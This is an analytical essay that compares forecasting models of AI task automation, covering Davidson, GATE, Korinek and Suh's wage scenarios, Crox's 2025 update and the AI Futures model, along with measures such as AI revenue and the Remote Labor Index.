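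The paper's second source is work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. GATE's 10% includes work that computers took over before 2020, which also helps explain the difference from Davidson. He weights by 2020 earnings, so such work counts for little or nothing in his figure. The two figures are compatible, and Davidson's whole list more closely matches GATE's other 90%.

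### A planner instead of a wake-up

Unlike Davidson's investors, who respond mainly to what AI can already do, GATE's planner anticipates what AI will be able to do. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software. It also divides the chips between training and running AI. It makes these choices to maximize the value people get from consumption over time, discounting future consumption at 5% a year.

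The planner knows where every threshold is, so it can start building chips years before AI crosses the first one. Moving a distant threshold changes spending immediately, because it changes when the investment will pay off. Waiting to build everything at once would be expensive. Under the default settings, doubling the stock of chips within a year costs ten times the normal price of the added chips, while increasing it by 10% costs about a third more than normal.

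Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a plan to spend $500 billion. The optimal figure is so high in large part because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that the planner predicts how real investors behave. The planner has reasons to invest that no company has, because it counts the whole $50 trillion and knows when it will arrive. Real investors don't know T to within several orders of magnitude, and competitors and customers would take much of the gain from any automation they paid for.

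GATE has optional settings for both problems. One reduces the effect the planner expects from research spending, by default to an eighth. The other makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The planner considers several possible automation curves, all but one of which flatten out below 100%. Each follows the same path until it flattens. As training runs grow, the planner sees whether automation has continued past each point where a curve flattens, and revises its plans. According to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*, over a fifth of output could still go into AI under this kind of uncertainty.

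This uncertainty is fairly mild. The planner doubts whether the last tasks can be automated, but knows how much compute they would take if they can be, and knows the spacing of all the earlier thresholds. An investor who thought T might be 1e33 or 1e41 would face a harder decision.

### What GATE leaves out

Like Davidson's model, GATE has no input for data and counts every algorithmic gain as progress towards every threshold. According to *GATE*, leaving out data could make its automation dates too early, especially for work that needs physical experiments.

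Another limitation matters more for T. The paper cites Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 1e28 to 1e31 FLOP. These are physical FLOP, so the limit doesn't rule out a T of 1e36.5. In GATE, algorithms can become up to 10,000 times more efficient by default, and compute spent running the AI can replace another factor of 316 in training compute. With both at their maximum, a physical run of 1e30 FLOP would be enough for full automation, but that is within the range where these delays could become a severe limit.

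On the other hand, AI in the model doesn't speed up research outside AI hardware and software, which probably makes the economic effects too small. The paper also mentions that the model has a fixed list of tasks and no competing firms, and that displaced workers either move to new tasks instantly or never work again.

The economist Ben Golub, in *GATE review*, considers the combination of AI engineering and growth economics the GATE paper's greatest strength. Putting both in one model makes it easier to see how the parts interact, but doesn't make the inputs more accurate. Epoch AI lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further work.

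### Bounded and unbounded tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is mainly about wages, which GATE doesn't calculate. Korinek and Suh also order tasks by compute. They define a task's complexity as the computation a machine needs to carry it out, rather than the computation needed to train the machine. Adding two numbers takes one FLOP, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many. A rising *automation index*, I, marks the most complex task that machines can do, and only people can do the tasks above it.

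Korinek and Suh compare two shapes for the distribution of tasks. In the unbounded case, which has a *Pareto* distribution, some tasks always lie above the index:

share left to people = I^(−λ).

A smaller λ means a thicker tail, with more of the work at very high complexity. In the bounded case, no task is more complex than I_max:

share left to people = 1 − log I ÷ log I_max.

The bounded formula gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, like the rising part of GATE's curve. The table compares it with two Pareto tails. People start with 40% of tasks in all three cases, close to the 39% in Korinek and Suh's simulations. In the bounded case, people have none left after 10 OOMs.

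| Growth in the automation index | Bounded | Pareto, λ = 0.1 | Pareto, λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 OOMs | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| 5 OOMs | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| 10 OOMs | 0% | 4% | 36% |
| 20 OOMs | 0% | 0.4% | 33% |

After 5 orders of magnitude, people have more work left in the bounded case than with the thinner Pareto tail. The early pace of automation is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of a highest threshold.

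### Why wages can fall before full automation

Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also pushes wages down by moving workers into a shrinking set of those tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labor. Saving pushes wages up because it funds new machines, which require human work alongside them.

Labour keeps its scarcity value only while

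capital ÷ labour > share automated ÷ share not automated.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the ratio of capital to labour starts at 4.6. If it stayed there, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. People would then work alongside machines on some of the same tasks, and a worker would earn no more than a unit of capital. With the simulations' starting values, the wage would fall by nearly two thirds, from 1.4 to 0.5. Output would keep growing, but the gains would go to the owners of capital.

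With an unbounded tail, the long-run result depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks, which is λ times the growth rate of the index. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow forever if this rate is below 18% a year and collapse if it is above. In the business-as-usual scenario the rate is 1%, and wages and output both grow at about 2% a year.

The same tail can therefore lead to opposite results. With λ = 0.1, if the index doubles every two years, as in Moore's Law, the human share shrinks at 3.5% a year and wages grow at about 7%. If the index instead grows twelvefold a year, like recent effective compute, the human share shrinks at 25% a year and wages collapse, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do. According to the abstract of the NBER version of Korinek and Suh's paper, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

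The business-as-usual scenario looks much less plausible at this pace. For automation to stay at 1% of the remaining work a year while the index grows twelvefold a year, λ has to be about 0.004, as in the last column of the table. Each tenfold increase in compute would then automate less than 1% of the remaining work. This comparison is rough, because the growth figure includes the size of training runs, while Korinek and Suh define a task's complexity by the compute needed to perform it. Growth this fast is also unlikely to last. Still, anyone who expects a thick tail of complex tasks to protect wages has to explain why a tenfold increase in compute would automate so little work.

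### Simulated outcomes

Korinek and Suh simulate two bounded scenarios, in which machines can do every task after 20 years or after five. They take these dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Wages rise a little in the 20-year scenario, then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows at 18% a year in the 20-year scenario. This rate follows from the assumed productivity of capital and people's willingness to save, so it isn't evidence about how fast an automated economy would grow.

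A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions. AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, but an endless tail remains. Wages collapse at first because there isn't yet enough capital to make labour scarce again. They begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. This may be the most useful scenario for thinking about partial automation, since it shows that the remaining tasks can support wages even after a severe fall.

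The recovery depends on capital continuing to accumulate. In another simulation, Korinek and Suh return to the business-as-usual tail but give land, minerals or some other fixed resource a 10% share of output. Wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity value after 25, even though there is no upper limit on the compute a task can require. Automating research pushes wages up instead, because better technology lets both workers and machines produce more. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model.

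Governments could also create a tail by reserving work such as judging or lawmaking for people. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding back automation in year 14. Wages would then keep rising, but the economy would give up a little output at first and eventually almost all the output it could have had.

### Whether a highest threshold exists

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) restates these scenarios and calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between them. Nottingham similarly argues in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that people keep their share of income in the reassuring scenario because the model assumes task complexity has no upper limit.

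In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) describes two competing views of the human brain. In the first, its abilities are effectively unlimited, so workers can keep moving to more complex tasks as machines take over the simpler ones. In the second, its abilities have a limit, and AI is approaching it fast.

The case for a limit is stronger, at least for cognitive work. A brain performs a finite amount of computation, so a task that a person can finish can't need unlimited computation from a machine with the right software. This limits the compute needed to *run* such a machine, but it is much weaker evidence about the compute needed to train one, which Cotra, Davidson and GATE estimate. A bounded distribution with a very distant limit would also look unbounded for decades.

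New occupations don't necessarily remove the limit. Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks and argue that new jobs only recombine them. Writing prompts for AI, for example, is a new job that combines old activities such as deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the result. If they are right, a fixed list of tasks is less of a problem than Davidson's critic suggests. But their tasks are too small for anyone to have measured, whereas Davidson can at least attach earnings to his.

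### How the spacing compares with Davidson's

Davidson and GATE both have a highest threshold, and their default curves are close. The table excludes the 10% of tasks that GATE treats as automated at the start and gives the compute needed for each share of the rest.

| Share of remaining tasks | Davidson (2020 algorithms) | GATE (2025 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 1e30 | 3.6e30 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 1.4e31 |
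| 20% | 1e32 | 5.6e31 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 3.4e33 |
| 100% | 1e36 | 3.2e36 |

On this measure, the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks is about 4.8 OOMs in GATE, compared with 4 in Davidson's model. The curves differ in shape mainly at the bottom, where the first 20% of tasks spans 2 OOMs in Davidson's model but only 1.2 in GATE, which spaces its thresholds evenly. Converting GATE's figures to 2020 algorithms would multiply them by about 32 and put its whole curve above Davidson's.

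The similarity between the two curves adds little support to either, because *GATE* takes its highest threshold from the same distribution by Cotra that Davidson adjusted, and cites Davidson's work in setting the spread. *GATE* uses separate evidence mainly for the starting share. Davidson's gap rests on a wider range of evidence.

Korinek and Suh assume that machines do 61% of tasks at the start, because their model then reproduces labour's 66% share of income. The 61% includes work that machines of any kind took over long ago, so it isn't comparable with GATE's 10% or Davidson's 1%. In the bounded scenarios, they set the highest threshold so that automation finishes on the dates Hinton predicted. The simulations can therefore show what would happen to wages if he were right, but they aren't evidence of when full automation will come.

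## Fitting the curve to present AI: Crox's 2025 update and the AI Futures model

Cotra, Davidson and *GATE* first estimate the compute needed for full automation, mainly by comparison with the brain, and then work down to partial automation. Forecasters can also start from existing AI. They estimate how much effective compute went into it and what share of tasks it can do, then add the further compute needed for full automation.

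John Crox updated Davidson's model this way in 2025, and his forecast for full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses Crox's work to explain why Cotra's dates were too late.

### From 2.5% to 100%

Crox's calculation goes as follows.

1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3e25 FLOP to train. Counting a threefold gain in algorithms each year since 2022, that is about 5e26 effective FLOP. Crox guesses the size of closed models from their prices, which puts OpenAI's o1 at about 1e27. He takes 1e27 as the figure for the best systems of late 2024.
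2. He estimates that those systems could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development (R&D).
3. From Davidson he takes a distance of 2 OOMs between 1% and 20% automation and 4 OOMs between 20% and 100%, or 6 OOMs in all.
4. Full automation then needs about 2e32 effective FLOP, not 1e36.

A simple interpolation nearly reproduces the last figure. If every doubling of the share below 20% takes the same number of OOMs, the three doublings from 2.5% to 20% take 1.4 OOMs. Adding the other 4 OOMs gives a total of 5.4, which implies a requirement of 2.4e32.

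These figures are relative to the algorithms of 2022, the base year on the model's website. With 2020 as the base year, they would be about nine times higher, at roughly 1e28 for the systems of late 2024 and 2e33 for full automation. Davidson's report gives a requirement of 1e36 with 2020 algorithms, but the website uses the same number with 2022 algorithms. Crox's requirement is therefore about 2.7 OOMs lower than the report's and 3.7 OOMs lower than the website's.

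Crox also raised the growth rates in the model. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run now grows by 150% a year instead of 55%. The labour and compute that go into software research grow by 140% a year instead of 18%. In the model, each doubling of those inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about three, each year.

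| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement saves eight years with the old growth rates but only about six with the new ones, because each OOM takes less time at the new rates. Growing from 1e27 to 1e36 at twelvefold a year would take just over eight years and end in early 2033. The simulation gives late 2034, probably because it caps the largest run at a tenth of the world's computing power.

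Crox's headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, not the output of this simulation.

### How much the starting share matters

Crox had only indirect evidence for 2.5%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR, the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well as people who had worked for four hours. With more time, the people improved much faster than the AI. In interviews with Epoch AI, researchers disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work, but expected coding to come first. As a rough check, Crox guessed that a researcher would pay about $500 a month for AI tools, which is 1.2% of a $500,000 annual salary.

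He considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable, but accepts that the true figure might be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%. The table applies the interpolation above to each of these shares. The last column assumes that effective compute grows twelvefold a year from the end of 2024, without AI speeding up that growth.

| Share of tasks at 1e27 | Distance to 100% | Compute for full automation | Years to reach it |
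|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.9 OOMs | 8e33 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 6 OOMs | 1e33 | 5.6 |
| 2.5% | 5.4 OOMs | 2.4e32 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 4.5 OOMs | 3e31 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 4.2 OOMs | 1.6e31 | 3.9 |

Raising the starting share from 1% to 10% brings full automation forward by only a year and a half. At the growth rate in Davidson's original model, the same change would bring it forward by almost four years. Crox's date is fairly robust to errors in the starting share, but mainly because he assumes such fast growth in effective compute.

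### Crox's three scenarios

Crox changed the starting share, the distance and the growth rates together in his scenarios. The aggressive scenario's compute requirement comes from the same interpolation, scaled to the shorter distance.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of R&D tasks in late 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Distance from 1% to 100% | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
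| Compute for full automation | About 2e30 | 2e32 | 1e35 |
| Yearly growth in physical compute | No slowdown | 4×, slowing to 2.5× | 4×, slowing to 1.5× |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 3× | 3×, slowing to about 2.25× | 1.5× |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035–36 |

In the central scenario, AI can automate 10% of R&D tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. Crox expected this automation to speed up AI progress very little until AI was doing more than 80% of the work.

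By November 2026, both of the outer scenarios looked wrong. The aggressive scenario predicted that AI would automate every task by the end of the year, and AI was nowhere near that. In the conservative scenario, AI doesn't speed up AI research much until the early 2030s, but METR estimated in November that it had already sped up research a lot at Anthropic. If METR is right, the speedup also came earlier than in Crox's central scenario.

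### Growth in effective compute since 2020

Crox estimates that effective compute has recently grown about twelvefold a year, and Alexander estimates 10.7-fold. Both take their figures from Epoch AI and assume a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, so they differ only on physical compute. Alexander multiplies separate growth rates for spending, FLOP per dollar and the length of training runs to get 3.6-fold a year. Crox uses the lower end of an overall estimate of four- to fivefold. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of two, which is small for these models.

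Crox and Alexander disagree more about what the earlier forecasts expected. Crox calculates that effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model, which is close to what Cotra's long-run growth rates imply. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year. His figure may include the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, when she thought the largest training run would reach $1 billion. Or it may be a mistake, since he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical compute.

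The growth rate of effective compute rose from 0.4 to 1.08 OOMs a year, a 2.7-fold increase. Crox describes the new rate as five times faster than the old one, but dates depend on the number of OOMs gained each year. From 2020 to 2026, growth of 2.5-fold a year would have multiplied effective compute by about 240, while growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by 1.5 million. The difference is 3.8 OOMs, almost as large as Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% automation.

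### Why Cotra expected slower algorithms

Alexander says that spending and chip prices developed much as Cotra and Davidson had expected. Most of the error in their forecasts came from algorithms, which he says improved by 200% a year instead of 30%.

The image-recognition study that Cotra relied on measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. That amount halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly towards a score in image recognition, but couldn't do the same for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

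This adjustment accounts for about a third of her error, measured in OOMs. The rest comes from the evidence itself, which showed a rate of only 1.7 times a year, far below three. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on how hard the target is. By the late 2010s, matching AlexNet was an easy target for which researchers had already found most of the simple savings, while many more remained to be found at the frontier.

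Cotra also assumed that better algorithms could cut the compute requirement by at most 3 OOMs this century for the medium-horizon anchor, which she thought most likely. A threefold gain every year from 2020 to 2026 would come to 2.9 OOMs, nearly reaching that limit.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for entering the rate of improvement as a single number instead of a range. Alexander thinks a range might have shown how much her forecast depended on that rate.

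### What a different rate does to the unit

The threefold annual rate is uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues, for example, also consider tenfold. The table shows how several rates affect the effective compute of the largest training run in 2026. It assumes a physical run of 2.2e26 FLOP, which is GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP after six years of 3.6-fold annual growth. The table includes the rates of 6, 16 and 60 only to show how much a wider disagreement would matter.

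| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total gain, 2020 to 2026 | Effective FLOP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 5× | 1e27 |
| 3× | 730× | 1.6e29 |
| 6× | 47,000× | 1e31 |
| 10× | 1 million× | 2e32 |
| 16× | 17 million× | 4e33 |
| 60× | 47 billion× | 1e37 |

On Davidson's best-guess curve, the largest run of 2026 would be near the point where AI can do 10% of cognitive tasks at sixfold a year, past the 20% threshold at tenfold, and past full automation at sixtyfold. If the highest rate is right, either the thresholds are much higher than Davidson thought or it makes no sense to express today's models in terms of 2020 algorithms.

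Fitting the curve to present AI removes part of this problem, because only the distance from present AI matters. But the rate of algorithmic progress still affects how long it takes to cover that distance. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, covering 5.4 orders of magnitude takes 5.2 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and 2.3 years if they improve sixtyfold a year.

A higher estimate of past algorithmic progress means that the same improvement in AI between 2020 and 2026 took more OOMs of effective compute, so the remaining improvement may take more too. A forecaster who raises the rate of progress but leaves the distance at 6 OOMs will probably get a date that is too early.

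### The distance Crox took from Davidson

Crox's method sets the starting point without brain comparisons, but it uses Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs between 20% and 100% automation. That gap rests partly on brain comparisons, and also on Davidson's estimate that full automation takes 1e36 FLOP, which Crox rejects.

Other parts of Davidson's work suggest different distances. He expected going from 1% to 20% to take at least roughly as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%. That would make the total 8 OOMs, the figure in Crox's conservative scenario, and would delay full automation by about 1.3 years at twelvefold growth. But Davidson used a smaller gap, 3 OOMs instead of 4, when he assumed a lower requirement of 1e33 FLOP, and that would bring Crox's date forward by about a year. These corrections are similar in size and go in opposite directions, so they don't show whether Crox's date is too early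 or too late.

The 2.5% starting share is also for AI R&D tasks, while Davidson estimated the distance for the whole economy. If AI research is easier to automate than other work, AI that can do 2.5% of R&D tasks would be able to do less than 2.5% of the economy's tasks, and the economy's last threshold would be further away. Crox expects R&D to be automated one to two years before the rest of the economy.

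The simulation also starts with AI somewhat more capable than Crox's estimate of present AI. With a top of 2e32 and a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson's formula implies that a 1e27 model can already do about 6% of the economy's tasks. With research thresholds 14 times lower, as in the earlier example, it could do nearly a fifth of research tasks. Crox notices a similar jump in the simulated AI of 2025 and attributes it to the shape of the curve. His late-2028 date therefore comes partly from this extra capability.

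The scenarios have a different weakness, because Crox calculated them in spreadsheets without the model's feedback from automation to investment and research. He assumed that AI adds little until about a year before full automation, then added the final acceleration by hand. The original simulation leaves out another delay, because it lets developers use each new algorithm immediately instead of waiting months to train the next model.

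### Thresholds from time horizons

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the brain comparison with trends in what AI can do. The project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, considers benchmark trends better evidence now that AI is good enough to measure. It still thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both used brain comparisons to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

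The model forecasts several milestones, including:

- *Automated Coder*, AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*, AI that can do all of a company's AI research without people;
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI in Davidson's sense.

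The original version derived the compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. It estimated how quickly the horizon grows with effective compute, then extended that trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Growth in compute, human labour and AI's contribution to research determined when a company would reach that level of effective compute.

Nobody knows how long the horizon needs to be. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered his estimate from three years to one year, measured at an 80% success rate. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

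The shape of the trend matters even more. Suppose the horizon has to double ten times, from two hours to about 2,000, and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes that long, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more, the total is 64 months. The project expects doublings to get easier, because AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

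METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this dependence. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that makes doublings easier or harder can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't rely on time horizons in this way. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but the difficulty of the last tasks remains uncertain.

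### Thresholds from coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold. The one it prefers uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

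Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The ratio (20 − 1)/(2 − 1) is 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of about May 2028. The table shows how much the result changes with other inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift required | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
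| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 |

The required uplift of 32 is the median in the full model. The uplift of 1.04 is close to Kokotajlo's lower bound and comes from a METR study. That estimate may be too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The last row uses surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. Taken literally, these figures give a doubling time of two months. The project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the second survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model above the company's usual trend.

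Uplift is closer than time horizon to the quantity the model requires, because it concerns real work at the companies in question. But the best evidence for it is employees' reports of their own productivity, and the first survey covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. Different estimates of present uplift can by themselves shift the forecast date by two years or more.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten times as much training compute also adds about 15 points, so revenue has risen roughly in proportion to effective compute. The forecaster must then guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is a less direct measure of ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

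All three methods give similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, but one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

### How the AI Futures model spreads thresholds across tasks

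The model spreads automation thresholds, but only within coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped logistic curve as capability rises. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, a few tasks would always remain for people, so the model uses a curve that would level off slightly above 100% and cuts it off at 100%, when AI can do every coding task.

An invented version shows why this detail matters:

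share of coding tasks = L ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), up to 100%

where s is the number of OOMs of effective compute above or below the middle of the curve, and L is the level at which the curve would flatten. If L is 1.1, going from 20% to 100% takes 3.8 OOMs. If L is 1.01, it takes 6. The two curves are almost the same for the first half of the tasks, so observations of early automation would do little to tell them apart.

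The model's curve depends on present uplift, how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty, and the compute needed for an Automated Coder (the threshold). When the threshold comes from time horizons or revenue, the model adjusts the spread of difficulty to fit it. When the threshold comes from uplift, the current growth rate of uplift sets the spread, and the model calculates the threshold. Unlike Crox's method, the model therefore allows present AI to affect the width of the range as well as its position.

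The model has no list of tasks outside coding. It treats *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, as a skill that improves continuously. AI Futures Project says its translation from research skills to other cognitive work is very rough. The model therefore has no equivalent of Davidson's 20% threshold for the economy. It is better suited to forecasting when AI takes over AI research than to forecasting how long AI will be able to do only some of the economy's work.

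The model also treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland expects that modelling data separately would make his predicted dates slightly later.

### Forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the project's forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, and both forecasters shortened their estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months.

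The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August moved their dates slightly earlier. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His version of the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

As another check, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

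A much larger change came in November 2026, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that level five months later.

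All of the update's authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis would help to show whether a twofold speedup will soon become much larger or level off when laboratories run short of compute for experiments.

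Mowshowitz largely accepts METR's conclusion but not the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the dates.

Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show much shorter time horizons than METR's tests do. The length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

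Naam's evidence is a serious problem for thresholds based on time horizons. It matters less for those based on uplift, because AI can make engineers much faster without finishing long tasks alone. But METR's finding of a twofold speedup also comes from scores on well-specified tests. If those scores are rising faster than AI's usefulness in real research, Anthropic may be further from automating its researchers than the November forecast assumes.

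## Measuring the share of tasks that AI can automate

Davidson's curve gives the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform at each level of effective compute. Nobody has tested it directly, which would require trying AI on a representative sample of the work people did in 2020, weighting each task by earnings and judging which changes firms could make within a year. Existing partial measurements of the share range from well under 1% to over 40%, mostly because they count different things.

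### What customers pay for AI

The simplest way to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated is by its revenue. Davidson values 1% of cognitive tasks at $500 billion a year, so dividing AI's annual revenue by $500 billion gives a rough percentage. The market estimates he cited in 2023, of $10–100 billion, put the share between 0.02% and 0.2%.

Spending by the laboratories has grown greatly since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Spending indicates the scale of the business, although it differs from revenue because investors pay for part of it. The same division with $40 billion gives 0.08%, and five companies of that size would come to only 0.4%.

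These percentages are probably far too low as estimates of what AI can do. Davidson's $500 billion is what people earned for the work, but competition pushes the price of AI towards the cost of running it, so spending on AI can greatly understate the share of tasks it automates. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated for about 0.1% of world output, or about $100 billion. Davidson's conversion would turn the same spending into 0.2% of tasks.

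Revenue from AI leaves out the difference between what AI is worth to customers and what they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates this difference at $172 billion a year for American consumers of generative AI by early 2026. Revenue also leaves out work that AI could readily do for firms that haven't yet adopted it.

Revenue can also overstate the share of tasks that AI can automate, because customers often pay for help with tasks they still do themselves. In a Stanford study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, reported by Webull, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of cases. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more. In a 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of such use as automation, compared with about half of use on its website. Low prices and slow adoption probably lower the estimate by more than this error raises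 it, so revenue is best read as a low estimate.

### Freelance projects

Giving AI real work and checking the result avoids the problem of prices. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) contains 240 freelance projects from the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The AI receives the client's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable. Human evaluators compare it with the one a paid professional made. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

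The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the ranking of 10 November.

| Best result at the time | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| At release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% |
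| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2 has a large lead. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is third with 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety calculates that the best score has doubled every three months, which can't continue, since two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Better models and changes to the test setup both contributed to the increase. For the July results, the testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety reports that this criticism improves the finished work, but doesn't separate its effect from that of the newer models.

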